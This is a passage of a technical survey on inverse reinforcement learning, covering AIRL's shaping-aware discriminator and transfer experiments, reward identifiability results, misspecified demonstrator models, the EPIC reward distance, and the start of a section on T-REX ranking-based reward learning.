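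The one-state task, in which the expert chooses two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, shows the advantage of the special form. The best discriminator of this form has exp(−c) / Z equal to 0.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second, whatever the learner does. When the learner reaches the same probabilities, D is 0.5 for both actions, as in GAIL. GAIL's costs are then equal, but with Z = 1, the cost function inside the special-form discriminator still assigns 0.22 to the first action and 1.61 to the second. Finn and colleagues conclude that GAIL's cost function cannot be recovered, because Ho and Ermon used an unconstrained classifier that ignores the policy's own probabilities.

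### From whole trajectories to single steps

The 2016 proof came without an implementation. Fu and colleagues built one, which they call GAN-GCL, and found that it learned only the simplest of four benchmark tasks. They attribute this to high variance and overfitting. With 50 demonstrations, a classifier of whole trajectories has only 50 examples of the expert's behavior and can easily memorize them. It also gives a single score to hundreds of actions, so the policy gets little information about which ones to change.

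A few sampled trajectories can also dominate the estimate, because the probability of a trajectory is a product over all its steps, so small discrepancies multiply. If the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities fluctuates independently by 0.1 at each step, their sum over 1,000 steps fluctuates by about 3.2, which changes the ratio for the whole trajectory by a factor of about 24.

Fu and colleagues therefore classify single steps:

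D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

The network f takes the place of the negative cost, and the policy's reward simplifies to

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Summed over an episode, this reward is the total of f plus a bonus for randomness, so training the policy on it is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with f as the reward. Fifty demonstrations of 1,000 steps each would now provide 50,000 single-step examples instead of 50 whole-trajectory examples.

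When the learner matches the expert, D is 0.5 everywhere, so f(s, a) must equal log π_E(a | s), where π_E is the expert's policy. In the maximum-entropy model, this logarithm is the advantage of the action, which is its value minus the value of the state. The advantage is a valid reward in the expert's environment, since an agent that maximizes it behaves like the expert, but it can fail badly in a different environment.

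### Reward shaping and a route that no longer works

The reason for the failure is reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their answer was

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Over an episode the added terms are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only −Φ(s₀) survives if the potential is zero at the end. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

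Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number and adding a constant, any change not derived from a potential can alter the optimal policy in some environment. The green blocks in CoastRunners were such a change. Under a potential, and without discounting, a boat gains no extra reward by circling back to its starting point, but in CoastRunners it collected reward from the blocks on every lap.

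For IRL the theorem is bad news, because r and r̂ produce the same optimal behavior and demonstrations of that behavior cannot distinguish them. (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result to the full set of changes that preserve optimal policies.) The advantage is one of these shaped rewards. In a deterministic environment where the true reward depends only on the state,

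A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

so the value function V plays the part of the potential.

A small example shows the damage. An agent starts at S. If it goes left, it reaches L and then a goal, where it receives a reward of 1. If it goes right, it reaches R and then a dead end. All other rewards are 0 and the discount γ is 0.9. Working backwards from the end, the value is 1 at the goal, 0.9 at L and 0.81 at S, and it is 0 at R and at the dead end. The advantages of the two actions at S are

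left: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0

right: 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.81 = −0.81

Everywhere else the agent has only one move, and its advantage is 0. (An entropy bonus with a weight of 1 would lower both numbers at S by about 0.37 and leave the gap between them at 0.81.) An agent trained on these advantages goes left, as the demonstrator did.

If the goal and the dead end swap places, the stored advantages still give 0 for going left and −0.81 for going right, so a newly trained agent goes left and reaches the dead end. A reward of 1 for reaching the goal state would give the left path a return of 0 and the right path 0.81, so the agent would go right.

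### AIRL's discriminator

Fu and colleagues separate the reward from the shaping inside the discriminator:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)]

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward the method is meant to recover, and h is a learned potential. The two train together as parts of one classifier. The classifier needs f to depend on the action, but g depends only on the state. The term h(s′) supplies this dependence because different actions lead to different next states.

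In the example, h can converge to the values computed above. Then f is 0 for moving left and −0.81 for moving right, which is what the classifier needs, while g is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. When the goal moves, one trains a new policy on g.

Like GAIL, AIRL alternates between training the discriminator and the policy, but it trains the policy to maximize the reward log D − log(1 − D). It uses TRPO for the policy updates in the continuous tasks.

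Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as from the latest policy. A reward trained only against the latest policy can lose what it learned from earlier ones, because mistakes that the policy no longer makes disappear from the training data. A new policy trained from scratch makes those mistakes again.

### What the theorems require

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Their main theorem assumes that the true and learned rewards depend only on the state, and that the learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal in the training environment. If that environment is "decomposable", the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and it is disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

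An environment is decomposable if all its states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Neither reward depends on the action, so this term must be the same for every next state the agent can choose from s, which means all those next states have the same potential Φ. In a decomposable environment, Φ is therefore the same for every state, and the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

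The example with two paths does not satisfy this condition. S leads to both L and R, but the goal is the only state that follows L, so the goal is not linked to the other states. A reward of 0.9 on L and 0 everywhere else explains the demonstrations just as well as a reward of 1 on the goal, because the left path has a return of 0.81 in both cases. Restricting g to states is therefore not enough by itself, since this reward depends only on the state and still leads the agent the wrong way after the swap.

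But suppose the agent can also wait in any state. L now leads to both itself and the goal, which links those two states. With a reward of 0.9 on L, the best policy would be to wait there and collect it repeatedly, so a demonstrator who walks on to the goal rules that reward out. Fu and colleagues mention adding a transition from each state to itself as one way to satisfy the condition, and they state that all their test environments satisfied it.

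A separate theorem, which also requires deterministic dynamics, shows that if AIRL's discriminator reaches its optimum, g equals the true reward and h equals the value function, each up to a constant. The reward's constant does not matter when episodes have a fixed length. But when an agent can end an episode early, for instance by falling, a positive constant encourages it to keep going and a negative one encourages it to stop.

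The argument fails when the dynamics are random. Suppose that in one move out of ten the agent slips and lands on the opposite side, so going left sometimes ends at R. When learner and expert behave alike, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 wherever the agent lands, so f must have the same value for a move left that ends at L and one that ends at R. This requires h(L) = h(R), but then f cannot distinguish left from right, so no choice of g and h reaches the optimum. Fu and colleagues treat f in random environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, which may be good enough in practice but does not guarantee exact recovery.

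The main theorem has a similar gap. Its statement does not exclude random dynamics, but with random dynamics the equation only requires every action from a state to give the same average potential, so linked states can still have different potentials.

Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics can depend only on the state. This is correct for rewards on states and actions. When two actions lead to the same place, the true reward is the same for both, and a learned reward that favors one would change the policy. The claim is too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state because, by the 1999 theorem, potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

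In the swapped example, for instance, recomputing f with the new transitions gives the right path a return of 0 and the left path −0.81, so the agent goes right. The stored advantages failed because they encoded fixed preferences for actions based on the old next states.

### The experiments

The smallest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and four actions, in which any action taken in one particular state earned a reward of 1. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when the learned reward depended only on the state, but it learned a shaped version when Fu and colleagues let the reward depend on the action too.

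Random transition matrices normally make the outcome of an action uncertain, so this success probably went beyond the deterministic case that the recovery theorem covers. The case was still favorable, because the average potential must be equal after all four actions in each of 16 states. This gives 48 equations for 16 potentials, and normally only a constant potential satisfies them all.

Two larger tests changed the environment between learning the reward and using it. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze by going around a wall on the left. Fu and colleagues then moved the wall so that only the route on the right was open. In the second, a four-legged simulated robot, the "ant", learned to run forward, after which they disabled and shrank its two front legs. The demonstrations again came from simulated experts. These are the average scores over five runs in the changed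 environments, where higher is better:

| What the agent brought to the new environment | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAN-GCL reward on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL reward on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
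| True reward, optimized with TRPO | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was almost as useful as the true reward. In the ant task, the disabled ant trained with AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, instead of running sideways like the original ant. No other learned reward or policy moved the disabled ant forward.

The comparison with GAIL is somewhat unequal, because AIRL's policy could be retrained in the new environment and GAIL's could not. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer, since both had a learned reward and could retrain. On the ant, the state-only version scored 130.3, while the version with actions scored −41.4. The gap came from restricting the reward to states, as the theory predicts.

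Fu and colleagues describe the behavior learned from AIRL's rewards as optimal or near-optimal. That description fits the maze but not the ant, where the score was 185 points below TRPO's score with the true reward. They report only averages, so the variation between the five runs is unknown.

On these continuous tasks, the reward function g was linear, and only h was a neural network with hidden layers. A linear function can reward forward speed but can hardly encode a particular gait, which may have helped the reward transfer to a different body.

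A further set of experiments tested plain imitation, with 50 demonstrations per task and no change of environment:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
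| AIRL, states only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

AIRL and GAIL were about equal, so learning a reward along the way did not make AIRL a worse imitator.

The state-only restriction had little effect on Swimmer and a modest one on Ant, but it cut the Half-Cheetah score by more than half, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. One possible reason is that the standard Half-Cheetah reward subtracts a penalty for large torques. Torques are actions, so g(s) cannot distinguish large torques from small ones applied in the same state. The penalty is probably not the whole explanation, since the standard Ant reward has one too.

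The theorems assume that the true reward depends only on the state, so they don't cover tasks where it also depends on the action. A designer who cares about effort can let g depend on the action, but then loses the guarantee that the learned reward will transfer, and rewards of this kind failed on the disabled ant.

### Later tests of transfer

The maze and the disabled ant became standard tests for later methods. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi and colleagues (2019) added a potential based on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. They report significantly better results than earlier IRL methods, and their transfer tests include both the maze and the disabled ant.

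Others had trouble getting AIRL's rewards to transfer. In *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arnob (2020) trained a version that reuses data from earlier policies so that it needs less interaction with the environment. It reached the goal in the changed maze, with widely varying results, but could not retrain the altered ant. Arnob notes that Fu and colleagues enlarged the ant's other two legs when they shrank the front pair, and suggests that these proportions may have made retraining easier.

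*oIRL* (2020) tested AIRL on harder combinations, in which a larger ant and an amputated ant had to find their way through a maze with two turns or push a large block. AIRL's average scores over 100 runs were 0.28 and 0.14 in the maze and 0.02 and 0.17 with the block. Training on the true reward gave between 0.86 and 0.98, so the tasks were feasible. AIRL was the baseline for a competing method, and the scores alone don't show how carefully it was tuned.

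The same doubt applies to a recent result available only secondhand. Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a normalized transfer score of 6 for AIRL and 96 for a newer method, TRIRL. Fu and colleagues had found that AIRL lost almost no performance in their own version of the maze.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such failures come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm, not from AIRL's design. They consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a condition on the matrix P of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another. They claim that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if the rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, is one less than the number of states. They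 show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition.

However, the two-path example is a counterexample to this proof. If the goal and the dead end both lead back to S, so that the agent keeps going around, P − I has the required rank. But a reward on L still explains the expert's behavior as well as a reward on the goal does, and it still fails after a swap. The proof goes wrong by averaging over the expert's actions, which discards the requirement that the potentials agree for every action separately. Fu and colleagues' argument depends on that requirement.

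The random matrices also model a maze or a robot poorly, because they allow a jump from any state to almost any other, while a physical agent moves only a short distance at each step. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to a few obstacles, but in their simulations the matrix departs further from the ideal as the obstacles grow wider.

Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They compared PPO, which learns only from the current policy's data, with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that reuses old data and so needs less interaction with the environment. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 preprint, examines the same choice and also favors using PPO to learn the reward and SAC to train the new policy.

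Zhang and colleagues tested this combination on three changes of maze and two changes to the ant, with five random seeds each. The rewards that AIRL learned with SAC transferred poorly. They attribute this to the high variance of the weights that correct for old data, although standard implementations of SAC do not use such weights. The rewards that AIRL learned with PPO transferred well when SAC trained the new policy. In all five cases, including the disabled ant, the resulting agent performed nearly as well as one trained with SAC on the true reward.

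## What behavior can and cannot reveal about a reward

When a learned reward fails in a new environment, the algorithm may be at fault, or the demonstrations may have lacked the necessary information. To separate the two, theorists suppose that the learner knows the dynamics and the exact probability of the demonstrator taking each action in every state. They then ask which reward functions could have produced that behavior. They call the reward identifiable if only one candidate remains, or if the remaining candidates differ only in harmless ways, such as by a constant.

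What behavior reveals about a reward depends on how we assume the demonstrator turns reward into behavior. In the earlier one-state task, the expert chooses the first action 80% of the time. If we assume the expert always maximizes reward, only rewards that score both actions equally, such as zero for each, fit the demonstrations, because a perfect maximizer would not choose a worse action 20% of the time. The learner would then infer that the expert has no preference between the two actions.

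Suppose a demonstrator chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Under the maximum-entropy model with an entropy bonus of weight λ = 1, the first action's reward must be higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and only a constant added to both rewards remains undetermined. With λ = 2, the same frequencies imply a difference of 2.77, so a learner that doesn't know λ cannot determine the scale of the reward either.

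### Watching the same person in several tasks

In the two-path example, a reward on L explained the demonstrations as well as a reward on the goal did. Swapping the goal and the dead end shows which reward the person has, because a person who wants the goal will now go right.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) developed this idea into a general method. It assumes that a person has an intrinsic reward θ(s) that is the same in every task, and that each task adds a known reward R(s). For a self-driving car, θ might cover courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers, while R rewards successful parallel parking. The person acts optimally for θ + R, and the agent knows the dynamics. Under these assumptions, two intrinsic rewards lead to the same behavior in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The scale of θ is no longer ambiguous, because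 the person trades θ off against a task reward of known size.

If the agent can design the tasks, it can find θ quickly. In every state, it lets the person either stay forever or move to a reference state with a reward of zero and no exit. If the person stays in s, θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and if they leave, it is at most zero. The agent then changes R(s) and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values for θ(s) each time. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine it to within 0.01. The number of states doesn't matter, because each demonstration covers the person's choice in all of them.

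Usually the agent has to take tasks as they come. Amin and colleagues let it propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than a tolerance ε. This may never identify θ. If the same task comes up every day, the agent learns nothing after the first demonstration, but it also makes no further mistakes. With d unknown reward values, their algorithm makes at most

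2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, whatever the order of the tasks. For 10 unknown values and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 1,570. That is a worst case, but they also prove that for some sequences of tasks, any algorithm's mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d.

### Recovering a reward up to a constant

Amin and colleagues assume a perfect maximizer and a reward that depends only on the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, let the reward depend on the action too and assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator with a known λ. They first determined exactly what one task leaves open. For any function v(s), the reward

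f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces the observed policy π, and v is then the demonstrator's value function. No other reward produces π.

With 16 states and four actions, a reward function consists of 64 numbers. The policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves one free number for each state. Behavior shows how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another in the same state, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from the states that follow.

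The terms in v are reward shaping, with −v as the potential. Econometricians had studied the same ambiguity earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to both Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to continuous states and actions, where rewards also remain undetermined for state-action pairs the demonstrator has no chance of visiting. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same set of candidate rewards and explores narrowing it with assumptions about the reward's sparsity and rank.

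Demonstrations from a second environment can provide the information needed to determine the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives one equation for every state and action, and subtracting the paired equations eliminates the unknown reward. With 16 states and four actions, this leaves 64 equations in 32 unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the solution determines the reward up to a constant. If they are almost the same, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Rawat and Rust report a 2022 proof that demonstrations from environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even when they don't fully identify the reward.

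A deadline can take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues credit this result to Kim and others (2021), who considered deterministic tasks of fixed length in which the reward does not change over time. At the last step, the demonstrator's choices reflect only the immediate reward, while at earlier steps they also reflect what comes later. The learner can use this difference to separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows. In the version that Cao and colleagues prove, it is enough that the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, and that the task lasts at least d + 1 steps.

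Even with a deadline, the layout of the states affects what demonstrations can reveal about the reward. A piece that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step alternates between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1/γ from that of every white one changes the return of all paths from a given square by the same amount, so no demonstration can reveal the change. If the piece can also stay where it is, this ambiguity disappears.

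The chessboard also violates AIRL's condition that all states be linked. Cao and colleagues extend AIRL's result to random dynamics if each state has at least as many actions with independent outcomes as there are possible next states.

### Which ambiguities matter

Full identification is often unnecessary. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a simple criterion: ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data would lead to the same result. They worked out what several kinds of data leave open, even in unlimited amounts:

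| Data | Changes in the reward that the data cannot reveal |
| --- | --- |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a maximum-entropy demonstrator | Shaping, and redistribution among possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, and rewards on unreachable transitions |
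| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards on impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards on impossible transitions, the overall scale and, in some environments, more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones, which show only the order of the returns. Under the noise model in the table, a person picks the better of two fragments 73% of the time if their returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time if they differ by 2, so the error rate shows the size of the difference. If error-free comparisons show that a person prefers A to B and B to C, we still don't know whether B is better than an even chance of A or C. An agent in a random environment has to make such choices, so error-free comparisons may not be enough to find the best policy. Most of the other kinds of data are enough, as long as the environment stays the same.

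Redistribution becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise makes the robot slip. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.9, as does a reward of 0 for success and 9 for slipping, so the robot behaves identically under both. On a floor where it slips half the time, the averages are 0.5 and 4.5, and the robot may learn to slip on purpose under the second reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics change, a learned reward that depends on an action's outcome can have any average. The problem doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state, or only on the state and action, which is one argument for AIRL's restriction.

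These results assume unlimited data, but real recordings provide little information about rare actions. If a demonstrator takes an action once in 10,000 choices, 1,000 recorded choices will probably not include it, and the formula of Cao and colleagues then gives it a reward of minus infinity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reports the same problem in two-player games, where the error bound for exact recovery depends on the inverse of the smallest action probability and can become exponentially large. It therefore aims for a reward that makes the other player respond approximately as they would under the true reward.

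### When the demonstrator's errors are unknown

These theorems all assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns a reward into behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. People make systematic mistakes, such as making inconsistent choices about the future and letting irrelevant numbers affect what they are willing to pay. A learner that doesn't know these biases has to infer them together with the reward.

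Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes, and an observer can see only the policy p(R). Even if the learner knows this policy for every possible situation, it cannot work out both R and p from the policy alone, because different pairs can produce the same policy.

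Many pairs of a planner p and a reward R produce the same observed policy. Any reward fits if the planner ignores it and always returns that policy. A perfectly rational planner also fits if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. If p and R are the true pair, then −R fits too, with a planner that flips the sign of the reward and then plans as p does. Watching the person do more tasks does not rule out these pairs, because they reproduce the person's behavior in every task.

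Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the same behavior can fit different rewards. Alice calls with a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, although Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because of the probabilities, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call.

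When many explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward must reproduce the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The explanation that the planner ignores its reward and the explanation that the person wants exactly what they do each need only a few instructions beyond the policy, so both are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is almost as simple as the true one.

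The last premise is that the true pair is longer than these. The true pair must specify how far each decision falls short of what the person wants, and the policy doesn't contain this information. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number shifts the price people will pay for chocolate more than the price they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this premise is a conjecture. They also note that program length depends on the programming language, and that one could invent a language in which the true pair is the shortest. But the claim that simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite doesn't depend on the conjecture, only on using a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

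Fairly weak assumptions rule out some of the false explanations. Assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the explanation that they have the opposite reward and act to minimize it. A person could still be perfectly rational and want only to take the actions they take, but restricting the reward to states rules this out because such a reward cannot score actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and note that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want. The maximum-entropy model is a strong assumption of this kind.

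Other data can help too. Alice's behavior in hands where she knows Bob's cards would show what she wants, assuming she plays those hands sensibly. The steps of her reasoning would also show it, but an observer would have to know what the symbols in her brain stand for. Rankings are another source, although people can also make systematic mistakes when they rank.

Shah and others tried to learn the planner in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite the paper as an anonymous draft, describe two ways to make this possible: training the planner on examples, or starting it close to noisy rationality and adapting it to the demonstrator's behavior. They call the work a promising first try.

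### How a wrong model distorts the reward

Most IRL methods assume a model of the demonstrator. If a person makes the same mistake in four cases out of five, the maximum-entropy model assigns the mistake a reward 1.39 higher than the correct action's, as if the person preferred it. More recordings make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

Assuming the wrong discount factor causes a similar error in the learned reward. Suppose a person chooses between a snack now, worth 1, and a meal in five steps, worth 3, with a discount factor of 0.7 per step. At the time of the choice, the meal is worth 3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.50, and a person who follows the maximum-entropy model takes the snack 62% of the time. A learner that knows the snack is worth 1 but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the meal is worth 0.50 / 0.99⁵ = 0.53. If both were available immediately, an agent trained on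 this reward would serve the snack, although the person values the meal three times as much.

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) warned of errors that arise when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong, including errors about long-term plans. A student may study every evening for an exam, and a learner that considers each evening separately will infer that the student enjoys studying. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyzed mathematically which errors the standard models tolerate. A wrong noise level is relatively harmless, since it mainly changes the scale of the reward, but a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics can change which policy is optimal.

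### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. The policy may do badly because training failed, or do well only because the environment is easy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned the order A, C, B still goes to A, so the error appears only when A is unavailable.

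Their measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, compares two reward functions directly. It first removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions, and E is the average over these draws. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, so all the Φ terms cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

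Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance between two rewards limits the return an agent can lose by optimizing one instead of the other, even under new dynamics. The loss is at most 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ), where D is the distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward. K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the trained policies use. The bound is loose, because if all rewards are 1 or −1 and K is 1, it exceeds the largest possible loss as soon as D is above 0.125.

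The experiments are more informative about AIRL. Gleave and colleagues trained several reward models in the maze with the movable wall, using data generated from the true reward, and then trained new policies on each learned reward. The distances below use transitions from a randomly acting agent, and higher returns are better.

| Reward function | EPIC distance from true reward | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
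| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | below 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from numerical rewards | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

AIRL's rewards failed even in the maze where AIRL had learned them. Yet the policies it had trained alongside them did well there, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05. The rewards were apparently reasonable on the paths those policies took but wrong elsewhere, where a new policy begins its training. Fu and colleagues had succeeded in this maze with the state-only reward, so the result seems to depend heavily on how one runs the algorithm.

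EPIC can also miss a difference between two rewards when the transitions used to compare them rarely reach the states where they differ. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30 in both mazes. Yet on transitions from the random agent, which rarely reached the spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. On the expert's transitions, it was below 0.001. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on a mixture of random and expert behavior, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

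## T-REX and learning to do better than the demonstrator

GAIL aims for a policy that behaves like the demonstrator, and AIRL aims for a reward under which the demonstrator's behavior is optimal. Both aims suit a skilled demonstrator, but many people who might want to teach a robot a household chore are bad at controlling the robot, and few people play complex video games well. For such cases, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX takes poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, and learns a reward that explains the ranking. An agent trained on that reward may then outperform the best demonstration.

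### How imitation inherits mistakes

If a demonstrator covers 12 meters in a running task where a good runner could cover 200, a perfect GAIL policy also covers 12 meters. An agent that simply maximizes a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL can do better, because it drops the errors that are modeled as noise. But the reward still encourages it to repeat consistent errors, which are modeled as preferences.

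If a second demonstration covers 5 meters and a person ranks it below the 12-meter run, a reward function that fits the ranking has to give more reward for something the 12-meter run has more of, such as forward speed. It doesn't have to make the 12-meter run optimal. A 20-meter run has even more forward speed, so it can have a higher return than either demonstration.

### The pairwise loss

T-REX trains a neural network r̂(s) that scores single states and needs no record of the demonstrator's actions. Write R̂(τ) for the sum of r̂(s) over a trajectory τ. If trajectory τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the probability that the network assigns to this order is

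P = exp(R̂(τⱼ)) / [exp(R̂(τᵢ)) + exp(R̂(τⱼ))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The loss for the pair is −log P, and training minimizes the sum of these losses.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse trajectory and 3 for the better one. Then P is e³ / (e² + e³) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two predictions were swapped, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Each update raises the predicted return of the better trajectory and lowers that of the worse one in proportion to 1 − P, so a pair has little effect when P is already close to 1.

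The loss also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 for every pair. A network that orders the pairs correctly gets a lower loss.

### Snippets and the missing simulator

Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes video frames as input. T-REX therefore cuts the trajectories into snippets and gives each snippet the rank of the trajectory it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since parts of a good run can be worse than parts of a bad one. But Brown and colleagues found that thousands of these noisy pairs, drawn from a small number of demonstrations, could train an expressive network.

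For the Atari games, T-REX also required the snippet from the better demonstration to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one. Otherwise the network might have to rate the opening of a good demonstration above the late stages of a bad one. The rule also favors rewards that rise as a game goes on, so it builds in an assumption that progress is good.

Because both snippets in a pair have the same length, adding a constant to r̂ in every state changes both returns by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged. Training on rankings therefore doesn't determine this constant, and neither does AIRL, even though the constant matters when episodes can end early. On Atari, Brown and colleagues passed the predicted rewards through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, to avoid problems of scale. This also made the reward for every additional step positive.

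Once the snippets exist, learning the reward is ordinary classification. Unlike GAIL, AIRL and classic IRL, T-REX trains its reward network entirely on recordings, without a simulator. It then uses the environment to solve a single reinforcement-learning problem.

T-REX finishes training the reward network before it trains the policy, so the policy's behavior cannot correct the network the way it does in guided cost learning. Errors in states far from the demonstrations therefore remain. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises this objection to both T-REX and its successor D-REX.

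### Simulated robots

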